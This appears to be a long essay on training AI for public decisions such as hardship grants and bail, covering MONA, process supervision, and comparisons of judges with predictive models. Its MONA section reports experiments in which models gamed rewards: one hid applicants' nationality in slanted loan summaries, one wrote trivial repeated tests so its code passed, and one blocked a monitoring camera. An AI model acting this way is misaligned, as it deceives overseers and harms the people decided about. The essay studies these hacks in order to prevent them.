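The hardest objection to answer is that an approval-directed system can never do better than its overseer's judgement. Christiano proposes improving that judgement by letting the overseer consult another approval-directed system when rating. Together, the overseer and this assistant only have to be clever enough to evaluate the system they are rating. Christiano describes this bootstrapping as central to the case for optimism, so the case is much weaker if the assistants share the system's blind spots.

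### Judging a decision before its results arrive

Ought turned this into a wider research programme in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022). People often trust work because each part makes sense, even if they haven't seen similar work succeed. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and the modules involved. Archaeologists trust the date of a stone tool because they can reason about the sediment it lay in.

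Process supervision applies the same idea to training. Developers break a long task into short steps that each make sense separately, then collect demonstrations or ratings for every step. For the hardship grant, the steps might be to check eligibility, assess the severity of need, look for anything unusual in the file, estimate what the grant would change, and weigh these against each other. An officer can judge an assessment of need on the day the system writes it.

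Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that this matters most where results arrive too late to learn from. They think that gathering data on the outcomes of policy and governance ranges from expensive to impossible. Systems that learn only from results will therefore improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, and slowest at institutional planning.

The argument is persuasive for a decision like the one in Tameside, since a council that changes how its schools select pupils may wait a generation to see the effect. It is weaker for hardship grants, because a department can wait six months, however inconvenient, and then train on what happened. It hardly applies to pollution inspections, where results come quickly.

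Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that training a whole system end to end will almost always improve its score on any single measure. They expected strong pressure to train systems this way, and noted that end-to-end systems had already beaten more structured ones in computer vision and language. But after such training, the system's parts no longer match their labels. The step labelled "severity of need" starts producing whatever number raises the housing figures, and an officer who reads it as an assessment of need will be misled.

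### How MONA works

Scoring the steps doesn't remove that pressure if the final result also affects how they are rewarded. Ordinary reinforcement learning with step scores teaches a system whatever process both looks good and leads to a high final score. Farquhar and colleagues designed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to prevent this. "Myopic" means that each step is trained only on its own score, not on later results.

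In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system in situation $s_t$ learns to choose the action $a_t$ that maximizes

$$R(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}[\text{all later rewards}].$$

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

$$R_{\text{now}}(s_t, a_t) + R_{\text{approval}}(s_t, a_t).$$

The approval term is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Suppose that a system summarizes an application for the hardship grant and then makes a recommendation from its summary. Training by MONA would go like this:

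1. The system writes a summary.
2. An officer rates how useful the summary looks for reaching a good decision, without seeing what decision follows.
3. Training makes summaries of that kind more or less likely on the strength of this rating alone.
4. The system makes its recommendation and receives a separate score, which changes how it recommends but not how it summarizes.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would also use the score in step 4 to train how the system writes the summary. Any style of summary that tended to precede high scores would become more common, even if nobody could see why it helped.

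This is how a system learns what Farquhar and colleagues call a multi-step reward hack, an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high score. They prove that MONA removes the incentive for such strategies. A system has an incentive to control something only if its action can affect its reward by affecting that thing. Under MONA, an action cannot affect the system's reward through later events. It can still affect the reward through the approval for the current step, so the system has a reason to influence the person who rates it.

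In a second proof, Farquhar and colleagues show that such a system can score at least as well as the official from every starting point. The proof assumes that the approval for each step equals the result an expert official would achieve by taking over after that step. The system then picks the best available step on the assumption that the official will do the rest. The official's own next step is one of the options, so the system's choice is at least as good. But the score is still the measured reward, and the proof requires approval that correctly predicts how the official would fare.

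MONA adds little when the system makes a single choice between A and B. With only one step, there is no later reward to exclude, and the outcome depends on which choice the officer rates higher. The method matters when a system handles a case over many steps and could use the early ones to set up a flattering result.

### What happened in the experiments

The experiment closest to a benefits office used invented loan applications. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A second model penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers rigged the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time and their nationality every time, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected. A correct decision earned 1 point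 and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering a penalty. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one summary, it wrote that a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. Changing the nationality labels greatly reduced the model's score, which shows that its decisions depended on them. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the labels did not affect its score.

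Monitoring would not have caught this, and did not cause it. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it in the tone. They think the model probably already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the training began. The finding should worry any department that plans to have one model brief another, or brief an officer. A summary slanted in every sentence would be much harder to challenge than the one the minister received in *Peko-Wallsend*, which left out a fact that someone could later point to.

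In another experiment, the same model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded for passing those tests. A separate model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning would write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on tests the researchers had withheld.

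The researchers also built a simple game on a four-by-four grid, called Camera Dropbox, where a player should push one box into a hole. The game ends if a camera detects a box going in, so a player who first blocks the camera can push in both boxes and score twice. Heath (2026), an independent researcher, checked the team's released data and reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary reinforcement learning ended up cheating 91.5% of the time and playing as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

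The researchers designed all three settings to encourage a system to cheat, and the two with language models lasted only two steps. They told the programming model that it was a "bad programmer" because it otherwise solved the problems too well to have anything to learn. A fourth setting, in which two models bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive because the models never settled into the expected collusion under either method. The results are good evidence that MONA works when the hack takes more than one step and the overseer's ratings don't depend on outcomes. They are weaker evidence of how often such hacks are possible in real casework.

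### Approval that depends on results

If an agency showed its officers what happened next to improve their ratings, the hack could return. Farquhar and colleagues tested something similar in the loan setting. They rated each summary by passing it to a copy of the model that training no longer changed, and checking whether the copy's decision earned a reward. The system again learned to slant its summaries so that the copy would accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones.

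Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. An overseer can ask whether a step would help them complete the task themselves, which is very safe but rules out anything they couldn't have finished. They can instead ask whether the step looks useful given that the system will carry on from there. This is less restrictive because judging a plan is easier than making one, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases. An overseer can also ask a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market. In the loan setting, though, traders might notice the slant, correctly predict a high score and so raise the approval of a summary that the overseer would have rejected. The last option is to wait for the real result and use that, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

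Officers in a benefits department should rate a summary or recommendation before they see the six-month housing figures. The department can still use those figures to check how well the whole scheme performs, as long as they don't become part of the rating.

Few departments could have an officer rate every step, so a model would have to learn to predict the ratings. Heath's main contribution was to try this in the camera game, replacing the perfect overseer with two small models. One estimated the chance that a move was part of intended play, the other estimated the chance that it was part of cheating, and the difference between the two estimates served as approval. In the best run, the player never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time.

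That is weak evidence of safety, because a player that fails at nearly everything has few opportunities to cheat. Heath makes this point and also notes that the runs were mostly single attempts of at most 3,072 training steps, while the original used about a million. Longer training might bring back competence or cheating. Nobody has tried it, so we don't know whether MONA still protects against cheating when the overseer is a rough approximation.

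### Whether scoring the steps costs performance

Developers used to assume that step-by-step ratings make learning easier, because a single final score doesn't reveal which step went wrong. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage is smaller than it seems. They assume that the true total is the sum of a hidden reward for each step. A learner that sees only the totals can look for the step rewards that fit them best, and then train as if it had known those rewards all along. With high probability, the error this adds to its estimate of a policy's value is at most of the order of

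$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded cases, $H$ the number of steps in each, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of reward rules under consideration and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure. Four times as many records halve the error. Four times as many steps multiply it by eight, so the guarantee then needs 64 times as many records. That is a steep price, but it grows as a power of the number of steps and not exponentially, as people had feared.

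The remaining term, $C$, measures coverage, meaning how much more often the new policy takes any particular step than officers did in the records. The proof needs coverage only of single steps, although people had expected to need coverage of whole sequences, where the differences can be much larger. Suppose a system makes ten unrelated choices and each time picks an unusual option twice as often as officers did. The full sequence of ten unusual options is then 1,024 times as common as in the records.

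So outcome training doesn't need vastly more data in principle. But the theorem assumes that the recorded total is what people care about, and it doesn't help an agency whose measure is incomplete or whose results take twenty years to arrive. It also doesn't help with kinds of decisions that officers never made, because the coverage term is then infinite.

Jia and colleagues also prove that developers can derive ideal step scores from outcomes by measuring how much better a step is than what some existing policy would do on average. Measuring this usually requires running the policy forward to see the results. This is close to what Farquhar and colleagues tried with the frozen copy, so the scores that are best for learning efficiently may also bring back multi-step hacking.

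Training on results alone can teach a model to check steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge solutions to mathematics problems. The model labelled each step as valid or not and then gave a verdict on the final answer, but it earned a reward only for its verdict. Training on 3,200 solutions raised its score from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on a benchmark for finding the first faulty step.

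The improvement depends on a close link between steps and result, as in mathematics, where a mistake in the working usually makes the answer wrong. On tasks where a model uses tools over several turns, the same method raised the model's accuracy in finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues predict a weaker effect wherever sound steps don't determine the outcome, and public decisions are an extreme case. An officer can weigh everything the statute requires, and the family can still lose its home in month five. Rewarding a system for predicting who keeps a home would therefore do little to teach it whether the officer had considered the right things.

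Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) ask the opposite question in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, namely when training on steps still produces the best result. Let $h$ be everything that has happened in a case so far. Their condition is

$$\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{process}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}^*_{\text{outcome}}(h) \quad \text{for every } h,$$

which means that every action that is best by the total of the step scores must also be among the best for the final outcome. The step scores can be wrong about how good an action is, provided they never put an inferior action first or level with the best.

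They tested this with a game in which a model pays for clues about a hidden target and then guesses. When they rewarded only the outcome, the model behaved much like the mathematically optimal player. When they rewarded each clue for its immediate usefulness, it behaved more like a player who considers only the next clue. They then gave each action increasing credit for later progress. Once each later step counted for somewhere between 90% and 95% as much as the step before it, the condition held throughout their test cases and the model's play stopped changing much. A small pretrained language model showed the same contrast between the two kinds of reward.

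Short-sighted scores would do similar damage in casework. A landlord's letter and a doctor's letter may together prove that an applicant can't stay where they are, even if neither proves anything alone. An officer who rates each request by what it immediately reveals would rate both low, and the system would learn not to ask for either letter. MONA relies on the officer to recognize that the letters are useful together.

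Officers who approve of funding A over B violate Wu and colleagues' condition outright, because B has the better expected outcome. They might do so deliberately, since the statute also requires attention to need.

### Plans the overseer doesn't understand

An overseer can only reward what they can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system trained with MONA would probably never have found AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol, because expert players first took it for a mistake. They present this as a trade-off, since a system that won't learn harmful strategies nobody understands won't learn excellent ones either. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking.

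Some alignment researchers think that training on approval would lose far more than a few brilliant ideas. A system that has worked through a 300-page file might propose asking a former landlord for a rent ledger from 2019. The ledger could decide the case or the request could waste two weeks, and an officer who hasn't read the file can't tell which without repeating much of the work. Confirming that the request is reasonable isn't enough, because hundreds of requests would look equally reasonable, and training on approval wouldn't reward the system more for choosing the one that would help.

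Christiano's bootstrapping is meant to address this problem, since an assistant could read the file and explain why the ledger matters. But the officer then has to trust the assistant, and may find its explanation no easier to check than the original proposal.

Approval training sacrifices less in many public decisions than it does in Go. If no officer can understand why a system recommends refusing someone a grant, the department can't defend the refusal to a court or to the applicant, so it loses little if the system never learns to make such refusals. An agency that chooses which factories to inspect loses more, because approval training would discard strange but accurate and harmless suggestions about where to look.

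### Approval as a target

Ratings are also a proxy, and a system can learn to get high ratings for proposals that don't merit them. Because officers rate a proposal higher when it comes with a good explanation, the system learns to write better explanations. This is useful when officers can check the explanations, which may otherwise gradually become more elaborate, then slanted, then false, because training rewards whatever persuades the officers. MONA doesn't prevent this, since persuading the overseer takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting a system argue for its own actions makes this kind of reward hacking more likely.

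Christiano's Hugh would have given a low rating to any plan to deceive him, because he understood the plan he was rating. An officer who reads a misleading summary doesn't recognize that it is misleading, and so rates it highly.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. An officer who checked a summary against the file one paragraph at a time would catch more slant. But smaller steps require more ratings, which makes a department more likely to return to learned overseers like Heath's. The loan summaries also suggest that some slants show up only when someone compares many cases.

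Short-sighted training may also fail to produce a short-sighted system. To predict what officers will approve of, a system has to predict much of what they would predict, including how each step will affect the case months later. It might come to pursue those later effects for their own sake. Training wouldn't discourage this, because it would improve the system's ratings, and the difference would appear only when the system's own aims conflicted with what officers would approve of. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that a system won't do it. The risk seems remote for a model that writes one summary and one recommendation, but it deserves more attention if a department plans to let an agent manage a family's case for a year.

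## Whether a copy of the official decides worse than an outcome model

Imitation and approval training both rely on officials' judgement, so it matters how good that judgement is, and bail decisions offer a way to test it. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and court records later show whether the people the judge released turned up. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes two models trained on New York City cases, one to predict what defendants did and the other to predict what judges decided. The copy of the judges made better decisions than the judges, and the model of defendants' behaviour did better than both.

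### Two models from one set of cases

New York law told judges to consider only one thing at these hearings, the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. (The study calls a missed date a "crime" for convenience.)

Between November 2008 and November 2013, judges decided whether to release 758,027 defendants. The researchers set aside 203,338 of these cases for a later check, trained their models on four fifths of the other 554,689, and tested them on the rest. The models used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including any missed court dates, but not race. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released later missed a court date.

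The outcome model estimates a defendant's chance of missing court using many small decision trees, each trained mainly on the errors of the trees before it. Its AUC was 0.707, well short of perfect, but it was good at identifying extreme cases. For the riskiest 1% of defendants, it predicted a 62.6% chance of missing court. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

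The researchers trained the other model, the predicted judge, on the same facts, but to predict whether a judge would jail the defendant. Its training data didn't include who missed court. To turn its predictions into decisions, the researchers ranked defendants by how likely a judge was to jail them and selected those at the top of the list for jail.

They compared both models with real judges as follows:

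1. Sort the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer.
2. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. The records show what all of them did.
3. On paper, jail more of these defendants in the order that a model recommends.
4. Compare the missed court dates that remain with those under the stricter judges. The groups saw similar defendants, because which judge heard a case depended on who was working that day.

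These are the results for the second most lenient group:

| Who chooses the additional people to jail | Extra detention needed to cut missed court dates by 9.9% | Cut in missed court dates from 6.6 points more detention |
|---|---|---|
| The actual judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| The predicted judge | 4.7 points | 13.4% |
| The outcome model | 2.8 points | 20.1% |

Kleinberg and colleagues say the predicted judge achieves roughly half of the outcome model's gain. That is right for detention in this group, which the predicted judge reduces by 1.9 points and the outcome model by 3.8. For missed court dates, the predicted judge achieves only about a third of the gain, reducing them by 3.5 points, compared with 10.2 for the outcome model.

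To test whether the copy did better only because it pooled the wisdom of many judges, the researchers trained separate copies on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. Each of these copies still outperformed the actual judges. The copy also outperformed real judges in national data on 151,461 people facing felony charges in 40 large urban counties. The national result is weaker evidence because those records don't identify the judges, so the researchers couldn't compare lenient judges with strict ones.

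### Why a copy can beat its original

Suppose a judge jails people with long records more often than others, and is also harsher toward defendants who avoid eye contact. A model trained to copy the judge from the record alone learns the first habit but not the second. If avoiding eye contact doesn't help predict who will miss court, the model has kept the useful part of the judge's reasoning and dropped an irrelevant part. If it does help, the model has lost useful information that the judge had.

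Psychologists have a formula for this called the lens model equation, which Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, give as

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}.$$

Here $r_a$ is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between their judgements and the outcomes. $R_e$ is how well the recorded facts predict the outcome under the best weighting. $R_s$ is how closely the expert sticks to a weighting of their own, and $G$ is how closely that weighting resembles the best one. $C$ is positive if the expert departs from their usual weighting for good reasons, such as a relevant fact that isn't in the file.

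A copy applies the expert's own weighting every time, so its accuracy is $G R_e$. Given enough data, a model trained on outcomes finds the best weighting, so its accuracy is $R_e$. If $R_e = 0.5$, $G = 0.8$, $R_s = 0.7$ and $C = 0.1$, the expert's accuracy is 0.34, the copy's is 0.40 and the outcome model's is 0.50. The expert would beat the copy only if $C$, which reflects the expert's unrecorded knowledge, were above 0.19, about twice the value assumed here.

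In this formula the copy can't predict the outcome better than the outcome model does, because $G$ can't exceed 1. In practice it might, if few results are recorded. An agency with 50,000 recorded decisions and 300 recorded results could probably estimate its officers' weighting much more accurately than the ideal weighting.

The idea of replacing experts with models of themselves is old. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg wrote about a "model of man", a statistical estimate of how much weight an expert gives each fact. Robyn Dawes called the method judgmental bootstrapping. In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan gave each fact a random positive weight and applied the same weights to every case. On average, these random formulas matched or beat human judges in five settings. Yu and Kuncel also cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, which found that experts tended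 to have very little useful knowledge that the model lacked.

Yu and Kuncel repeated the random-weights test on 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists with doctorates had scored the candidates on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and combined the scores into an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel kept the seven scores but combined them with arithmetic instead. The table gives the correlation between each overall rating and the supervisor's later rating of the candidate's job performance. The figures for random weights are averages over 10,000 runs.

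| How the seven scores became one rating | Company A | Company B, 1980s | Company B, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist's overall judgement | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One set of random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At Company B, the psychologists did about as well as a formula whose weights changed at random from one candidate to the next, and all 10,000 formulas with fixed random weights did better. The psychologists still contributed knowledge to these formulas by supplying the seven scores. The random weights were also always positive, which builds in the knowledge that more leadership is better than less. At least 23 psychologists rated the candidates at each company, so some of the inconsistency may be disagreement between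 psychologists who were each fairly consistent. The researchers tested the best-fitting weights on the same candidates they used to fit them, which makes those weights look slightly better than they should.

### Mistakes that a copy keeps

Averaging officials' decisions removes errors that vary from case to case, but not errors the officials share, such as favoring tidy letters. A copy may make these shared errors more consistently than any official does.

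*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model of hiring. An algorithm that learns from human decisions can remove a human bias only if those decisions are noisy enough, because a recruiter who sometimes departs from the usual preference provides examples of the results. If the decisions are too consistent, the algorithm turns the bias into a rule or makes it worse.

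Giving a copy more information can therefore do harm. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained an algorithm to predict judges' jailing decisions from the pixels of defendants' mug shots alone. It accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in those decisions. The predicted judge in the New York study was built without photographs, which may be part of why it did well. A copy trained on the photographs too would have resembled the judges more closely and might well have learned to jail people because of their faces, which no bail statute makes relevant.

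### Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done

A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the records show outcomes only for people whom judges released. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, know that they are a bad sign and never release a young defendant who has one. The records would then show only how young people without tattoos behaved, and a model trained on those records would wrongly treat young people with tattoos as equally safe.

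The comparison with stricter judges avoids most of this problem because the model only jails people whom a judge had released. But it assumes that the most lenient judges aren't unusually good at using facts missing from the file. If they were, the people they released would be safer than their files suggested, and a model trained only on those people would predict too few missed court dates among the people whom stricter judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues trained such a model, and its predictions were about right. They also checked whether defendants did better than predicted when a particular judge was releasing more people than usual, and found no detectable difference.

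Their most ambitious estimate needs stronger assumptions. If the outcome model made every decision in New York, missed court dates could fall by about 25% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the share of defendants in jail could fall from 26.4% to 15.4% with no more missed dates, which is the 42% reduction that Coglianese and Lai quote. Either policy would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to guess how those people would behave by looking at released defendants with similar files. They also tested the most pessimistic guess, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. Under that assumption, the model would still deliver 58% of the original reduction in missed dates, or 44% of the reduction in jailing. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but information that judges had and the files lacked is unlikely to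 explain all of it.

### What else the judges may have wanted

The scoring favours the outcome model because it measures missed court dates, which that model was trained to predict. If judges also cared about keeping a parent at home or an employee in work, the predicted judge might reflect some of that concern, and the scoring would count the resulting decisions as mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias: a model seems to beat a decision-maker because the comparison leaves out something the decision-maker values.

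The researchers looked for several such values in the judges' decisions, including racial equality and the prevention of violence. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the people judges jailed and 90.1% of those the outcome model would have jailed, and a version of the model that matched the judges' figures for each group kept almost all of its advantage. With the same number of people in jail, the model would also have reduced rearrests for violent crimes by 15%. The researchers also checked whether full jails had forced judges to release risky people, and the result hardly changed when the model had to work within the same limits.

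The data contained nothing about jobs or families, so Kleinberg and colleagues used an indirect test, a 1981 experiment in which eight of sixteen Philadelphia judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those eight judges changed their decisions to follow the guidelines more closely. The researchers infer that judges had not already been doing what they thought best. This is fairly weak evidence, because a judge may follow official guidelines out of deference or to avoid blame.

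Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, test whether any preferences, combined with any private information, could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions. If none could, the judge must be misjudging the risk. Among the 25 judges with the most cases, at least 20% failed this test. In the earlier study, the outcome model outperformed every one of the 25 busiest judges. The newer figure is much lower because the test accepts almost any explanation for a judge's decisions other than misjudged risk, and judges who pass may still be making mistakes that it can't detect.

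Even this test has to limit what judges may care about, because otherwise some set of preferences would justify any decision. The researchers let the judge's preferences depend on the defendant's race, either alone or combined with age or with whether the charge was a felony. A judge who was lenient towards parents for their children's sake could therefore fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk. New York also changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so the judges in these data worked under rules that no longer apply.

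The judges who failed reacted too weakly to differences in risk. A copy could partly correct that. If judges are only slightly more likely to jail a high-risk defendant than a low-risk one, a copy that ranks defendants will still put the high-risk one first. But a copy can't correct the error of a judge who gives the most weight to the wrong facts.

### Officials who beat their copies

In a large mid-Atlantic city, judges receive an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release each defendant and can override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. On average, overrides raised the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage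 points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They used the recorded facts in much the same way as their colleagues, so their advantage seems to have come from facts that weren't in the data. To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained models to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of their decisions, as in New York, while the skilled judges did better than the model of theirs.

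Copying only an agency's best officials would not solve the problem, because the copy would lose what makes them the best. The agency would do better to find out what those officials notice and record it. In a survey, the skilled judges said they gave much more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, while the less skilled judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. A bail form could, for example, have a field for the defendant's finances.

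The less skilled judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they jailed more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. A copy trained on defendants' files wouldn't learn this habit, because those files don't include the other person's arrest.

These results depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved, which the researchers extrapolated from the records of more lenient judges. The findings about why some judges do better are only suggestive. Still, they show why Kleinberg and colleagues' result shouldn't become a general rule that copies beat officials. Whether a copy does better depends on whether the particular official's extra information is useful.

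The skilled judges had served for about as long as the others, so experience doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two groups. People may learn little from experience if they don't soon find out whether they were right. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) found in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that algorithms' advantage over people at predicting reoffending was particularly large when the people received no immediate feedback. A hardship officer who never hears what happened to an applicant is in much the same position.

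Better predictions help only if they change decisions. The New York estimates assume that judges would always follow the model's recommendations. In a review of research on real courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that AI tools have had modest or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The large simulated gains are therefore closer to what a fully automated system might achieve than to what an agency should expect from giving its officials a score.

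### Which decisions resemble bail

Bail suits an outcome model unusually well. The law specifies the result that matters, the courts record it within months, and the effect of jail on a defendant's chance of fleeing is already known, so the judge only needs a forecast. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) distinguish such decisions from ones that depend on cause and effect. In their example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, while someone considering a rain dance to end a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

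Choosing which factories to inspect for water pollution is an umbrella decision. Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody knows what inspectors would have found at the factories they didn't visit. An agency can deal with this by inspecting a few factories at random.

When sentencing, a judge may consider the risk of reoffending but also has to think about deterrence, retribution and remorse, which the data don't measure. This makes sentencing different from bail, even though both involve the same courts and many of the same defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues say it would be foolish to conclude that a model could improve sentences just because it predicts reoffending better than judges do.

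The hardship grant differs from bail in two ways. The officer needs to know how much the grant would change an applicant's prospects, which makes the decision closer to the rain dance, and the statute requires the officer to consider severity of need as well as the result. Officers may also know things that aren't in the file. The St. Louis caseworkers seem to have had some sense of who would gain from longer help, and a copy trained on their records might lose some of that skill. But nobody could say an outcome model would decide better here without first deciding how much need should count.

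Some decisions have no outcome to train on. Canadian judges who hear refugee appeals decide whether a claimant qualifies for protection, and no later event reliably shows whether they were right. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, estimates that two judges who approve the same share of claimants would still disagree on 13% of claimants. A copy could treat these people more consistently, which might be an improvement for them. But no outcome comparable to a missed court date would show whether the copy had removed the judges' noise or their insight.

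## Whether AI systems can weigh a case as officials do

Even when no later event shows whether a decision was right, researchers can give officials and a model the same file, change one fact at a time, and see which changes affect each one's decision. Most such experiments use judges rather than benefits officers, and most use general language models. Those models were trained on a great deal of judges' writing, whereas the model that predicted New York judges' decisions was trained only on what judges did.

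### A war crimes appeal

In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal. A court had convicted a senior military officer of helping another army commit war crimes, and the judges had to determine whether such help is criminal only if it is specifically directed at the crimes. Half the judges received an earlier ruling that favoured upholding the conviction, and half received one that favoured reversing it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and later helped run a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

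Remorse after a war has little bearing on whether someone is guilty of crimes committed during it. But the judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold Vuković's conviction than Horvat's, and the earlier ruling had no detectable effect on their decisions. When Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 law students, the students followed the ruling and ignored the remorse.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave each of the four versions of the appeal 25 times to GPT-4o, OpenAI's most advanced model when they began. GPT-4o behaved like the students. It upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when the earlier ruling favoured upholding it, and about 22 percentage points less often when the ruling favoured reversal. The defendant's remorse made no significant difference. GPT-4o differed most from the judges when Horvat was the defendant and the earlier ruling went against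 him. It upheld his conviction every time, while the judges did so only about 40% of the time.

These judges were legally free to depart from the earlier ruling, which was persuasive rather than binding, and 31 judges spread over four versions is a small sample. Still, none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. An AI that copied them would have to let a defendant's remorse sway it and then leave the remorse out of its explanation. Procedural fidelity requires considerations that a decision-maker could defend, and by that standard GPT-4o did better than the judges, even though it failed to imitate them.

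### Asking the model to be more like a judge

Posner and Saran then tried to prompt GPT-4o to decide as the judges had. They asked it to predict how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, and it answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. They also told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too. It mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but treated it as irrelevant, and its decisions no longer varied with the earlier ruling.

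They also gave it a 1949 article by Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. But when Posner and Saran told it to decide the case by each judge's philosophy in turn, it upheld the conviction every time. One of these philosophies was legal realism, the view that judges do, and often should, look past formal rules to policy and morality. GPT-4o could describe this way of reasoning, but when told to use it, it gave policy arguments for the rule it was already applying.

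The abstract of Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported that no prompt made GPT-4o decide more like the judges. The published version reports one exception. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, the defendant's character affected its answer. They count this as a step towards the judges, but as they describe it, the effect was in the wrong direction, because the model was more likely to agree with the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic.

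Newer models mostly decided less like the judges than GPT-4o did. Twelve of fourteen reruns, on various models and settings, came out closer to the students. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by an average of 58 to 60 percentage points, against 21 for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Scout and, at one setting, GPT-4.1 did favour the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran had shortened the trial judgment and the earlier ruling to fit GPT-4o's limits, and they suggest that these models responded to subtle cues lost in the cuts. That explanation is doubtful, because the cues were in the facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

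### A car accident in another state

War crimes appeals are rare, so Posner and Saran's next experiment used a more ordinary case, which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger suffers severe injuries in a car crash, and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive the full amount, but Kansas law at the time capped such awards at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

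In a Wyoming case, the rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann treated that as the state where both people lived at the time. They also varied which of the two people was more sympathetic.

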